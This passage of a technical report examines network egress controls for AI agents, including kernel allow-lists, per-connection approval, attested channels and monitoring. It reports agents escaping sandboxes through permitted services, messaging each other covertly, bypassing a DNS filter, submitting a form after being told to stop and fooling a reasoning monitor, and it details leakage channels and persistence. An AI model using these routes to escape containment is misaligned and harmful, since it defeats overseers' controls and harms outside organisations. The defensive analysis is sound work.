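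In his tests, when two agent programs kept their own shell, file and web tools alongside the gateway, the model used those tools and never used the gateway. He offers three remedies: a program that detects such overlapping tools in the configuration, an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, and keeping all secrets on the gateway. He considers the last one strongest because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no credential to use. For an agent that already holds valuable data, restricting the network matters at least as much, since sending the data to a stranger requires no credential.

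These results come from one author testing his own design. The attacks used misleading text, and none involved hostile code searching for another way out. The gateway also can't stop a harmful sequence of calls if each call is allowed on its own.

A gateway like aiAuthZ, which applies rules to tool arguments, suits tools with well-defined arguments, such as those that send payments or emails. A shell is harder to govern this way because its argument may be a script, and checking the script's text can't reliably show what it will do. Since the coding agent needs a shell, its operator could use the gateway for structured tools and run the shell in a sandbox whose only exit is the session's proxy, which applies rules to the requests the script sends.

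## Approving one connection at a time

The coding agent's allow-list is short because the company knows both destinations in advance. Suppose the agent also needs to read a library's bug report on issues.example.org, a public site where anyone can post. Dana approves the site, and the operator's software adds it to the allow-list. Ten minutes later, an injected instruction in a build log makes the agent post source code there. The kernel allows the connection because the rule contains only a destination, so Dana's approval covers any later connection to that site.

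This is a form of time-of-check to time-of-use gap, where something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied the more familiar form in AI agents, where someone alters a file or an API response after the agent checks it but before the agent uses it. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, three countermeasures together reduced the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work that found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. With a standing network rule, the destination stays the same but the request changes, as when Dana approved reading a page and the agent used her approval to publish source code.

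Current products leave this gap open. According to Gopalakrishna, Claude Code's sandbox asks the user about a new host and then allows it for the rest of the session. NVIDIA's OpenShell blocks an unknown host until an operator widens the policy.

### Narrower standing rules

One way to reduce the gap is to make the standing rule more specific. *ProcRoute* (Sagayam, 2026) does this by setting permissions for each application. It was built at Bloomberg for laptops on a company's private network, where any program can normally use the routes meant for a few approved ones. ProcRoute puts each approved application in its own cgroup, and an eBPF connect hook checks internal destinations against that application's permissions. In a test, it blocked all 82 unauthorised attempts and added 3.6 microseconds to the median connection time. It also approved no connections by mistake across 1.2 million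 attempts during policy reloads.

Like any connect hook, this one doesn't affect connections that are already open, so if the operator withdraws a permission, a background program that runs every second has to close them. ProcRoute also wouldn't distinguish between the coding agent's two requests to issues.example.org, because the same application makes both.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes into account what a process has done before. Its eBPF programs label a process when it reads a particular file, and pass the label on to its child processes and to files it writes. A rule could refuse connections to issues.example.org from any process that has read source code. The kernel would apply this rule before the system call takes effect, so nothing could change between the check and the connection. But a coding agent has usually read source code before it needs a bug report,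 so the rule would often block the legitimate request too.

ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8% of 190 test cases, compared with 45% to 49% for three systems that check tool calls. The cases came from rules in real software projects, such as running the tests before committing a change. Less than 1% of the operations in the full set of rules involved the network, so the result provides little evidence about egress. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added about 1.4 microseconds to a connect() call.

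### Holding a connection in the kernel

Connection Escrow, which Gopalakrishna published in October 2026, requires a new decision for every TCP connection. It relies on the socket cookie, a number that the kernel generates for each socket and that is unrelated to web cookies. According to eBPF Docs' *Helper function bpf_get_socket_cookie*, the number is 8 bytes long and stays the same for the socket's life, and programs can assume it is unique.

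When curl tries to fetch the bug report, the following happens:

1. curl calls connect() with the site's address, 198.51.100.20. An eBPF program on the pod's cgroup saves the socket cookie, the original address and port, the cgroup and the process ID in a map. It then replaces the destination with the address of an interceptor, a program on the same machine but outside the pod. From curl's side, connect() succeeds as usual.
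2. The interceptor accepts the connection. A second eBPF program has recorded which cookie belongs to which local address and port, so the interceptor can find the cookie and read back the original destination.
3. curl sends its ClientHello. The interceptor waits up to 150 milliseconds for the first bytes, stores at most 4 kilobytes of them and forwards nothing.
4. The interceptor describes the connection in a record and sends it to a service that approves or refuses connections.
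5. The service returns a signed verdict. If it is a valid approval, the interceptor connects to 198.51.100.20, sends the stored bytes and then copies traffic in both directions. Otherwise it resets curl's connection.

The real destination receives no packet until step 5, so it cannot detect a refused connection. The interceptor only copies encrypted bytes, so curl still checks the real site's certificate.

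The record for this connection might contain:

```
socket        cookie 48213
process       4471, curl, hash of the program file
cgroup        the coding agent's pod
workload      spiffe://company.example/agents/coding-agent/session/7f3a
destination   198.51.100.20, port 443
first bytes   TLS ClientHello for issues.example.org
```

All these facts except the first bytes come from the kernel or from trusted software on the machine. The interceptor hashes the program file through the kernel's reference to it, so renaming the program doesn't change the result. It finds the SPIFFE ID by looking up the cgroup in a registry of pods, which it fills from Kubernetes' records. The agent doesn't present a certificate, so this identity is only as reliable as the machine and the cluster that supply it.

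### A verdict for one socket

An approval service decides whether to allow each connection. Gopalakrishna calls it a verifier, but this report uses "approval service" to avoid confusion with the eBPF verifier. The service runs in its own pod and has its own signing key. An operator writes rules for each SPIFFE ID, and these rules can depend on the destination, the port and, for unencrypted HTTP, the method and path. Each rule allows the connection, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide. The operator can also limit how many connections a workload may open per minute.

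The agent can't approve its own requests. Its connections to the approval service go through the interceptor, and the service always refuses them. The service also ignores records without a valid authentication code, and only the interceptor has the key needed to make one.

Each field of the verdict restricts how the approval can work:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Escrow ID | Identifies the held request, so that the interceptor can reject an answer to a request that is already closed |
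| Socket cookie | Prevents the approval from releasing a different connection |
| Hash of the destination and first bytes | Prevents the approval from releasing the same socket to another server or with another opening request |
| Decision | Allows or refuses the connection |
| Issue and expiry times | Prevent later use of an old approval |
| Nonce, a number for one use | Makes each verdict unique |
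| Signature | Shows that the approval service issued the verdict |

When the interceptor accepts a verdict, it marks the escrow ID as used in the same step, so two copies of the verdict arriving together can't release two connections. If the agent connects to issues.example.org again, the new connection needs another verdict.

The interceptor also sets a deadline, which was one second in the tests. If no verdict arrives in time, it resets the connection and closes the request, and a later approval has no effect. The system fails closed when the approval service is slow or unavailable. A person can rarely answer within a second, so human approval needs a longer deadline, and some programs will time out before it ends.

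### What the tests measured

Gopalakrishna tested the prototype with 36 checks on Linux 6.18. In each check, a program in a pod's cgroup took an action, and the test recorded what the destination received. The table groups the checks by the property they tested.

| Property | What the tests tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A refused connection sends nothing | Connections to a forbidden address, TLS connections with a forbidden server name, and UDP traffic to outside servers | The destinations received nothing |
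| The record identifies the source | Connections from the agent, a child process and a renamed program | The record named the right pod each time |
| The agent can't reach the approval service | A direct connection to it | The interceptor held the connection and the service refused it |
| An approval works once, for one socket | Verdicts with the wrong key, socket or destination, an expired verdict and a repeated one | The interceptor rejected all of them |
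| The system fails closed | No answer, a late approval, and a stopped approval service | The connection never reached its destination |
| Rules and limits apply | Forbidden HTTP requests, and a third connection under a limit of two | The approval service refused them |
| The log shows tampering | One edited entry | The chain of hashes broke at that entry |

All 36 checks passed. A version that uses netfilter instead of eBPF passed the 33 checks that apply to it. These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but the same person wrote the system and the tests. The test agents were simple scripted programs, so the results don't show how the prototype would hold up against an AI agent that kept trying to get around it.

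The delay depended mostly on how many connections arrived at once:

| Test | Median hold | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 200 connections, one after another, within one machine | 4.3 ms | 6.8 ms |
| 16 programs at once, within one machine | 32 ms | 48 ms |
| 600 connections from six pods, on a one-machine cluster | 18 ms | 38 ms |

Evaluating the policy took only 24 microseconds of the 4.3 milliseconds. The exchange with the approval service took the most time, 2.2 milliseconds, and identifying the process took another 0.9 milliseconds. A task that opens 200 connections one after another would take about 0.9 seconds longer, which is small compared with the time a language model needs to respond. The interceptor is a single Python process, so a compiled one could probably handle more connections at once.

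The interceptor held and released all 600 connections in the cluster test. Every one was to a permitted service, so the test shows that the system gates each connection under load, but not that it correctly refuses forbidden ones under the same load.

Gopalakrishna also compared the Connection Escrow prototype with a proxy setting. An agent program sent two posts to a forbidden service, one through an HTTP library that reads HTTP_PROXY and one through a plain socket that doesn't. The proxy refused the first post, but the second reached the service. Connection Escrow stopped both. This is good evidence for enforcing a rule in the kernel, but not for approving connections individually, because an ordinary kernel allow-list that omitted the service would also have stopped both posts.

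The advantage of individual approval depends on the approval service's rules, which the paper deliberately does not specify. If the service always allows issues.example.org, Dana's approval is again a standing one, with a few milliseconds of delay added to each connection. The second connection can get a different result only if the rules depend on something that has changed, such as the number of recent connections or a person's judgement. Gopalakrishna suggests deciding most connections automatically and holding only the ambiguous ones. That seems right, since people who are constantly asked for approval are likely to stop reading the requests.

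### Checking every write

For an HTTPS site, the approval service receives the server's name but not the request, so it can't distinguish reading a bug report from posting one. Connection Escrow has an optional content check that can distinguish them without the TLS interception a proxy would need.

The check uses a uprobe, an eBPF program that runs when an ordinary program reaches a chosen function, in this case the function in the agent's TLS library that encrypts outgoing data. The uprobe copies the text just before encryption and passes it to the interceptor, which holds the encrypted version while a model scores the text. The interceptor then releases the encrypted data or resets the connection. It needs no TLS key, and the agent receives the real server's certificate, so programs that accept only a particular certificate should keep working. But the interceptor reads the contents of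 requests, so it needs the same protection as an intercepting proxy.

The first version checked only the first piece of encrypted data and then allowed the connection to continue without checking the rest. That isn't enough, because HTTP lets a client send many requests over one connection. If the coding agent read the bug report and then posted source code over the same connection, a check on the first request would miss the source code. With HTTP/2, the first piece of data isn't even a request.

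The current version checks each write, meaning each call to the encryption function. Gopalakrishna had test programs send a harmless request and then one containing a secret over a single connection. The server received both requests with the first version, but only the harmless one with the current version. The result was the same for three common ways of building TLS into a program: OpenSSL as a shared library, OpenSSL compiled into the program, and Go's own TLS library. In further tests, the interceptor correctly handled a write that the library had split into three encrypted pieces, and it kept apart two simultaneous connections from the same program.

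The scoring model is a placeholder that looks for features such as card-like numbers and sensitive words, so the tests demonstrate the holding mechanism but not the quality of the judgement. The prototype reads at most 16 kilobytes of each write and needs another component to read HTTP/2 headers. Gopalakrishna tested it only with TLS 1.2, within one machine. The interceptor refuses to send encrypted data that arrives without the matching unencrypted text. Because the check relies on observing a library inside the agent's own process, it suits only agents that are honest but might follow an injected instruction.

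Connection Escrow is a prototype of about 2,150 lines of code by one independent author. It covers only IPv4, so the operator has to block IPv6 separately, for example by giving the sandbox no IPv6 route. The eBPF programs must be in place before the agent starts, and DNS still needs its own restrictions. The prototype also relies on a trusted host, so Gopalakrishna proposes adding attestation of the loaded programs.

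### Approving an encrypted channel

A company that rents machines may not want to trust the host at all. *Grimlock* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the game company Roblox for agents that call each other across different hosts and clouds. Each agent runs in its own confidential virtual machine. Another confidential virtual machine on each host runs a proxy, called a guard.

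Suppose the coding agent asks an agent at another cloud provider to search a long build log. The request goes as follows:

1. The coding agent calls connect(). eBPF programs in its virtual machine redirect the connection to the local guard, as they do with all its network traffic.
2. The local guard opens a TLS 1.3 connection to the guard on the other host.
3. Both guards compute a channel binding, a value that identifies this particular TLS connection.
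4. The responding guard returns a signed measurement from its processor that includes a hash of the channel binding.
5. A separate service checks the measurement against the operator's policy and issues a scope token, a short-lived permission for this task on this connection.
6. The receiving guard checks the attestation result, the token's scope, audience and expiry, and the channel binding. It then decrypts the request and passes it to the other agent.

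Neither agent's code needs any changes. The kernel does the encryption once the connection is open, to reduce the load on the guards.

The channel binding is necessary because genuine evidence about a machine doesn't show who is at the other end of a connection. An intermediary could open a separate encrypted connection to each guard and relay the evidence between them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a random challenge alone doesn't prevent this, so the evidence must also include something specific to the session.

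TLS provides a suitable value through a function called an exporter, which derives new values from the connection's secret keys. The two ends of a connection get the same result, and a different connection gives a different one. Whited (2022), in *Channel Bindings for TLS 1.3*, standardises a 32-byte value of this kind. Knowing it doesn't help anyone decrypt the traffic, and programs must not use it as a secret key. Grimlock computes its version as

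```
cb = Exporter(TLS, label, context)
```

where the context contains a fresh random number, the intended recipient and the requested scope. An intermediary would have two connections with two different values, so evidence from one would fail the check on the other. Changing the recipient or the scope would also change the value.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes this link differently, using the temporary public key that the server sends during the handshake. The key is visible on the network, so the method works without changing the TLS library, but it relies on the virtual machine's kernel and that library to generate and use the key correctly.

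Grimlock attests the guard after the handshake. Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, supports this order because evidence describes a machine only at the moment of signing. On a long connection, the guards can repeat the attestation without reconnecting. Sardar reports relay weaknesses in several systems that attest during the handshake and knows of no attacks on post-handshake attestation, though a formal proof is still in progress.

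A scope token is narrower than OAuth's sender-constrained tokens because it works only on the channel for which the service issued it. A thief who copied the token would have to control that channel to use it.

Wu and colleagues give no measurements in their three-page paper. They report neither the delay nor any test of whether the eBPF programs catch all traffic. Figures in Sardar's draft suggest attestation could be slow. Markus Rudy measured a different system, Contrast from Edgeless Systems, and found that opening a connection and producing the evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD processors and 1,020 on Intel. Checking the Intel evidence took another 340 milliseconds. These are preliminary results from one laboratory. Grimlock can reuse a guard's earlier authentication and do some of the work in parallel, so its delay may be shorter.

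The design also shifts trust elsewhere. The deployment diagram published with Wu and colleagues' workshop version shows the eBPF programs running in the kernel of the agent's own virtual machine. As with other filters inside a guest, adding a packet filter outside the virtual machine would be useful, even on a host the company doesn't fully trust. The processor's protection can also fail if an attacker has physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* addresses this by adding proof that the machine belongs to an organisation the company trusts.

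### Choosing what to bind

The four systems differ mainly in how much an approval covers and whom the operator has to trust.

| | What an approval covers | What the operator must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcRoute | One application's connections to a range of internal addresses, until the policy changes | The host's kernel and the program that manages the rules | 3.6 microseconds per connection |
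| ActPlane | Actions by a group of processes, depending on what they have read or run | The host's kernel and the rules loaded before the agent starts | About 1.4 microseconds per connect() call with 32 rules |
| Connection Escrow | One socket, to one destination, with one opening request | The host, the interceptor, the approval service and the cluster's control software | 4.3 milliseconds per connection |
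| Grimlock | One TLS connection, for one recipient and scope, until the token expires | The processor, the attested virtual machines and the service that checks the evidence | No published measurements |

Connection Escrow and Grimlock solve different problems. Connection Escrow applies before a connection leaves the machine and doesn't need the destination to take part, so it works for any site on the internet. Grimlock needs a guard at both ends, which rules out ordinary outside services, but unlike Connection Escrow, it gives the receiving side evidence about the caller's guard and the task.

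A standing allow-list is enough for the coding agent's two internal services, because an approval service would return the same decision every time. Holding connections is worth the delay for destinations like issues.example.org, where the operator can't decide in advance which connections are legitimate. Grimlock would make sense if the company's agents ran on other companies' machines, but Roblox or someone else should first publish tests of its speed and security.

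## What a determined agent can still do

An agent that keeps trying other routes after each refusal can still use everything the rules permit, even if every control works as intended: the kernel refuses every destination that isn't on the allow-list, the build service checks every token, and the session's proxy keeps its key and token out of the sandbox.

An agent can be this persistent without an attacker's help. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents rarely gave up on evaluation tasks, even ones that appeared impossible. In the evaluation involved in the July 2026 incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model beforehand. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An operator can give an agent less reason to try to get around the controls by setting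 tasks it can finish with the access it has, and by accepting a report of failure as an answer. For example, if someone has removed the record of build 4127, the coding agent should be able to say so and stop.

### Each control against each adversary

In the table, a control "holds" if it does the job stated in the first column. A control can hold while the agent does harm outside that job.

| Control and its job | Agent that makes mistakes | Agent misled by injection | Hostile code, or a determined agent | Attacker who controls the host |
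|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel allow-list: refuse other destinations | Holds | Holds | Holds if the agent can't exploit a flaw in the sandbox or kernel | Does not hold, unless another machine repeats the check |
| Server-name filter: refuse other sites | Holds | Holds | Holds if it checks that name and address agree, and no other site shares the address | Does not hold if it runs on that host |
| Workload identity: show which workload is calling | Holds | Holds | Holds if the key stays outside the sandbox, though the code can still call through the proxy | Does not hold for identities issued to that host |
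| Scoped, short-lived token: limit the operations | Holds | Holds | Holds if the service checks every request correctly | Holds for operations that no workload on that host may request |
| Proxy's request rules: refuse other requests | Holds | Holds | Holds if the proxy is the only exit and has no exploitable flaw | Holds if the proxy is on another machine and is still the only exit |
| Approval of each connection: refuse unsuitable ones | Holds if the rules or the reviewer recognise the problem | Same assumption | Same assumption, and no exploitable flaw in the kernel or interceptor | Does not hold |
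| Content check in the agent's TLS library: refuse harmful text | Holds if the classifier is right | Holds if the classifier is right | Does not hold | Does not hold |
| No network: refuse everything | Holds | Holds | Holds if the agent can't exploit a flaw in the sandbox or kernel | Does not hold |

Most entries in the fourth column depend on some piece of software having no flaw the agent can find. A second control adds less protection when it depends on the same software as the first. For example, a container and the filter on its cgroup both depend on the host's kernel, whereas the build service checks tokens on another machine.

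Podala Narasimha drew up a similar matrix of ten threats and eight groups of controls, in which at least two groups mitigate each threat. For every threat, at least one main control is outside the agent's process. These entries, like the ones above, come from reasoning about designs, not from attacks on a running system.

Persistence matters because a small chance of failure grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent probability p of finding a gap, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

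```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

For p = 1/10,000, the chance of at least one success is 0.2% after 20 attempts and 63% after 10,000. An agent learns from its refusals, so real attempts aren't independent and the chance may rise faster. Podala Narasimha proposes a circuit breaker that halts the agent after repeated refusals and refers the case to a person. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) lists repeated failures followed by new approaches among the signals that operators should monitor. The coding agent has two services and a short list of operations, so even a limit of 20 refusals per session would be generous.

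### A permitted channel can carry forbidden content

Suppose the company lets the coding agent post its diagnoses to an issue tracker that another firm hosts. The diagnosis field has to accept free text, so the agent can send out any text that fits. The allow-list restricts the destination and the proxy restricts the form of the request, but both would let through a diagnosis that contained a password. Gopalakrishna lists this limit among the non-goals of Connection Escrow when it runs without its content check.

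A volume cap at least limits how much data an agent can leak. If the proxy allows 60 requests an hour with bodies of at most 4 kB each, the agent can send no more than 240 kB of body text in an hour.

| What might leave | Size | Minimum time at 240 kB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A password of 12 characters | 12 bytes | One request |
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | One request |
| 5,000 customer records of 200 bytes | 1 MB | About 4 hours |
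| A source-code repository | 10 MB | About 42 hours |
| The data that Grok Build had uploaded when the capture ended | 5.1 GiB | About 2.6 years |

Like the rate limit on DNS lookups, the cap works well for bulk data but doesn't protect a key. Credential injection keeps the agent's own keys out of the sandbox, but a build log may contain someone else's. Podala Narasimha recommends that tools remove tokens, keys and personal data from logs before returning them. The cap also applies to each session separately, so ten sessions at once could send 2.4 MB an hour. The tracker's limit should cover all sessions together.

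A read-only service still receives some information, since the agent chooses what to ask for. If the agent may request any of 10,000 builds, each choice conveys at most log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. At 60 requests an hour, the limit is about 100 bytes an hour, roughly 1/2,400 of what the tracker allows. For builds.internal, this information reaches only the company's own logs.

The better remedy is often to remove the channel. A session that reports its diagnosis to Dana doesn't need the tracker, and a per-task allow-list would leave it out. Some products make such narrow lists difficult. GitHub adds an organisation's firewall entries to each repository's own list, doesn't let the repository delete them, and allows all subdomains of a listed domain. An organisation should therefore keep the shared list very short and put everything else at repository level. GitLab's sandbox has some default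 domains that customers can't change.

If a provider hosts the model, the agent's software has to send the context there, which leaves an outside channel that is hard to remove. Podala Narasimha counts this as a residual risk that an operator can reduce by keeping sensitive data out of the context and agreeing on data handling and storage terms with the provider.

### A permitted service has connections of its own

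An agent that can take over a permitted service, or make it act on the agent's behalf, also gains that service's connections. GitLab points out that automated build machines, hosted sandboxes and tool servers all share this structure. Its *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that operators overlook what a service can reach when they ask only what data could leave through it, as they usually do when adding one such as packages.internal to the allow-list.

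The July incident at OpenAI is the clearest evidence that a determined agent can escape through a permitted service. The sandboxes had no internet access, but the package service they could reach did. Agents got out through it and went on to compromise Hugging Face.

For the coding agent, the operator can write down each machine's permitted connections and follow them:

```
sandbox              →  the session's proxy
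the session's proxy  →  builds.internal, packages.internal,
                        the authorization server, the DNS resolver
builds.internal      →  its database and log store
packages.internal    →  the public internet
```

The sandbox's own list has one entry, yet the last line leads outside. GitLab offers four defences, which fit this case as follows:

1. Block the operations that a client never needs. A build client only downloads files, so it has no reason to call the registry's administration, configuration or token-renewal functions. The proxy's rule of GET requests to one path format already excludes them.
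2. Restrict the service's own outbound connections. The registry should reach only the public registries that it copies from.
3. Monitor the service. Its normal traffic is monotonous, with short connections, small downloads and few errors. Long connections, bulk data moving outward, a run of requests for packages that don't exist, or any administrative call should raise an alert.
4. Treat the service as if it faced the internet, because an untrusted workload can reach it. This means prompt updates and proper authentication, even though the service has only an internal address.

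A read-only mirror is a stricter control than restricting the registry. The company copies approved libraries into a store at set times, and the store has no outbound connections, so an agent that took it over would gain no new route out. New libraries aren't available until the next copy, which is tolerable for diagnosing builds but annoying for developers who want the latest version.

The mirror should refuse uploads for another reason. OpenAI reports that its agents used the package service to exchange messages, although most of their sandboxes should have been isolated from one another. A shared service that accepts writes connects all the sandboxes that can reach it. An operator who needs agents to upload files can give each session its own storage area that other sessions can't read.

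OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it has since designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service can't by itself provide unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. These changes apply GitLab's second defence throughout a research environment. That defence seems the most important of the four because it still works when the service has an undiscovered flaw.

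### Tools that act outside the sandbox

The coding agent might call a tool server that fetches web pages. The server opens the connection, so the sandbox's kernel filter never applies to that connection. If the server's own access is unrestricted, the agent can ask it to contact any site.

The defence is to give each tool server its own allow-list, identity and tokens, as if it were another agent. A general page-fetching tool could then reach only the sites the task needs. The server should also receive evidence of which agent is calling, so that it can apply different rules to the coding agent and an agent that researches the open web. Podala Narasimha applies the same default-deny rule to third-party tool servers, because a compromised server could otherwise send out whatever the agent gives it.

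The same product may run some agents inside the boundary and others outside it. According to GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems*, the company's network controls apply to flows but not to its chat agent or to agents in a developer's editor or command line. Local agents ask the user before they run terminal commands or make API calls that write data, but flows don't ask for approval. A company that sets a strict allow-list for flows still has to decide what a developer's local agent may reach, and could enforce that by running the agent in a separate sandbox.

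Files can have the same effect as tools. GitLab's sandbox lets an agent write to the current directory, which for a coding agent is usually the repository. Other programs, some with more access than the agent, later read those files. According to InfoQ, the Cloud Security Alliance calls this a "trust handoff" flaw, in which the agent stays within its limits but a trusted component outside the sandbox acts on its output.

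Operators should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted until someone has reviewed it. The machine that builds the agent's branch needs its own sandbox, with an allow-list no wider than the agent's and no production credentials. A person should approve changes to build scripts and configuration, even if ordinary code changes don't need approval. If a later program needs only one piece of data from the agent, such as the name of a failed test, it can accept that value in a fixed format and ignore the rest.

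### Harmful requests within scope

A token shows that the coding agent may read payments builds, but not that reading the next one is a good idea. Podala Narasimha calls this the risk of harmful but policy-compliant actions, such as restarting a service that the agent has permission to restart but shouldn't. An injected agent can also write a misleading summary or propose a code change with a subtle flaw. If the coding agent told Dana that a harmless test had caused the failure, she would have the wrong answer even though every network control had worked.

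A destination filter won't stop an agent from submitting a web form on a site it is allowed to use. In October 2026, Anthropic published results from a wider review of how its Claude models had behaved in tests and internal use. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it. Another run sent invented information to the police through a tip form, which flagged it as spam.

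Podala Narasimha's main defence is to sort tools by risk. Tools that only read can run automatically, and so can tools that propose a change, because a person reviews it before it takes effect. Tools that change a production system directly need approval for each call. The approval expires and includes a hash of the tool and its arguments, so the agent can't use it for something else. For the coding agent, proposing a fix as a pull request (a change that a developer reviews and merges) would almost always be enough.

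Rules can also forbid actions that are nearly always wrong. In Podala Narasimha's sample policy, the Kubernetes API server refuses any request from an agent to delete a workload or reduce it to zero copies. The rule applies to the agent's identity, so it holds even if someone calls the server directly with a stolen token. Hourly caps on the number of changes limit the damage from mistakes the rules don't cover.

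Another defence separates reading from acting. In a design called CaMeL, which Podala Narasimha recommends adapting to Kubernetes, one component reads untrusted text and another plans the actions without reading that text. For the coding agent, the reader would return the name of a failed test from the log, and the planner would decide what to do with it. An instruction in the log could make the reader return the wrong name but couldn't add a step to the plan.

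Approvals delay work, so they suit payments, deletions and messages to outsiders better than every file download.

### What the laboratories changed

Two other cases from 2026 involved different controls. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration left internet access open in environments that should have had none, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Press Trust of India reported that in September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a DNS filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped the run.

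Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in the same evaluation partner's environments. Neither Anthropic nor the partner had noticed the open connections at the time, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected the intrusions either. Attempting a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox before the agent starts would have been a simple way to find such a fault.

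Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners who test pre-release models with reduced safeguards to follow these rules, and says that it follows them itself:

- The evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only permitted outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox.
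- The partner verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the partner has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, with an instruction to stop and report any it finds.
- The partner confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions. It gives the network boundary as an instruction, "You should not access the internet", and not as a claim about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
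- A monitor that has been given the scope checks the run as it happens, ends it if the model goes outside that scope, and alerts a person.

The rule about wording exists because Anthropic's prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, and the models often treated real systems as part of a simulation.

Anthropic says it began a company-wide effort on its own infrastructure in April, before the disclosures. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. The coding agent's operator combines the same two kinds of control. The effort had not covered evaluations well enough, especially those that partners ran.

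Immediately after the incident, OpenAI also paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It rebuilt its controls and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It now requires stronger sandboxes for model-generated code and for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, which addresses part of the trust handoff problem.

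The Tribune reports that in October, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports the restriction. Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others. The cases that prompted the restriction included models that worked around site limits and, in some instances, ran commands on outside servers. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than its earlier incidents.

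Anthropic also tested its automatic detection and blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools blocked every one. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result is weaker evidence that the tools would block a new one. Removing live access doesn't depend on recognising bad behaviour in advance, but it makes the tests less realistic for any model that will later use the web, a trade-off the company acknowledged in July.

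### How much should depend on the model

The incidents are good evidence for Podala Narasimha's principle that the model is not a security boundary. In a September assessment, Anthropic said it believed that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. According to GitLab, OpenAI has similarly observed that an agent's privileges and network connections still limit what it can do.

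The assessment also shows how hard it is to judge a model's conduct even afterwards, when investigators have far more evidence than an operator who must decide within seconds. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

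The opposing view is that useful agents need so much access that containment alone isn't enough. An agent that researches the web or answers email needs broad access, and it could do most of its potential harm using that access, as in the case of the police tip form. OpenAI combines security, which limits what a system can affect, with alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely, and monitoring, which allows people to respond. Anthropic likewise treats secure infrastructure as one of several necessary layers and says that Claude should behave appropriately when the other layers fail.

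A model's conduct makes a measurable difference. Anthropic simulated the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems. Even so, 30% is much too high for a company to give such a model open access and rely on its conduct.

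Monitoring has a mixed record too. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of its goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

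Delays also limit what monitoring can prevent. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its system identifies concerning activity. Its teams should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that hour, an agent could send out 240 kB, including any key, through a channel capped at 240 kB an hour. Anthropic's live classifier acts sooner, blocking a flagged action before the tool call runs. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

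An alert is also useful only if someone understands it. An OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the full activity came on 19 July.

How far an operator can rely on containment depends on the task. For the coding agent, which needs two internal services and a few operations, containment is nearly sufficient, and monitoring mainly serves to detect failed controls. For an agent with broad web access, the operator has to rely more on the model and its monitors, and should withhold confidential data and standing credentials and require a person's approval before the agent sends anything important. A model's good record is a reason to expect fewer incidents, but it doesn't justify opening a connection that the task doesn't need.

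### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested kernel filtering, workload identity, scoped tokens and an inspecting proxy together against a frontier model that was trying to get out. Podala Narasimha proposes experiments but reports no attack-success rates. Gopalakrishna's 36 checks used scripted programs. Kodathala tested frontier models against a gateway for tool calls, but the tests did not include hostile code looking for other ways out.

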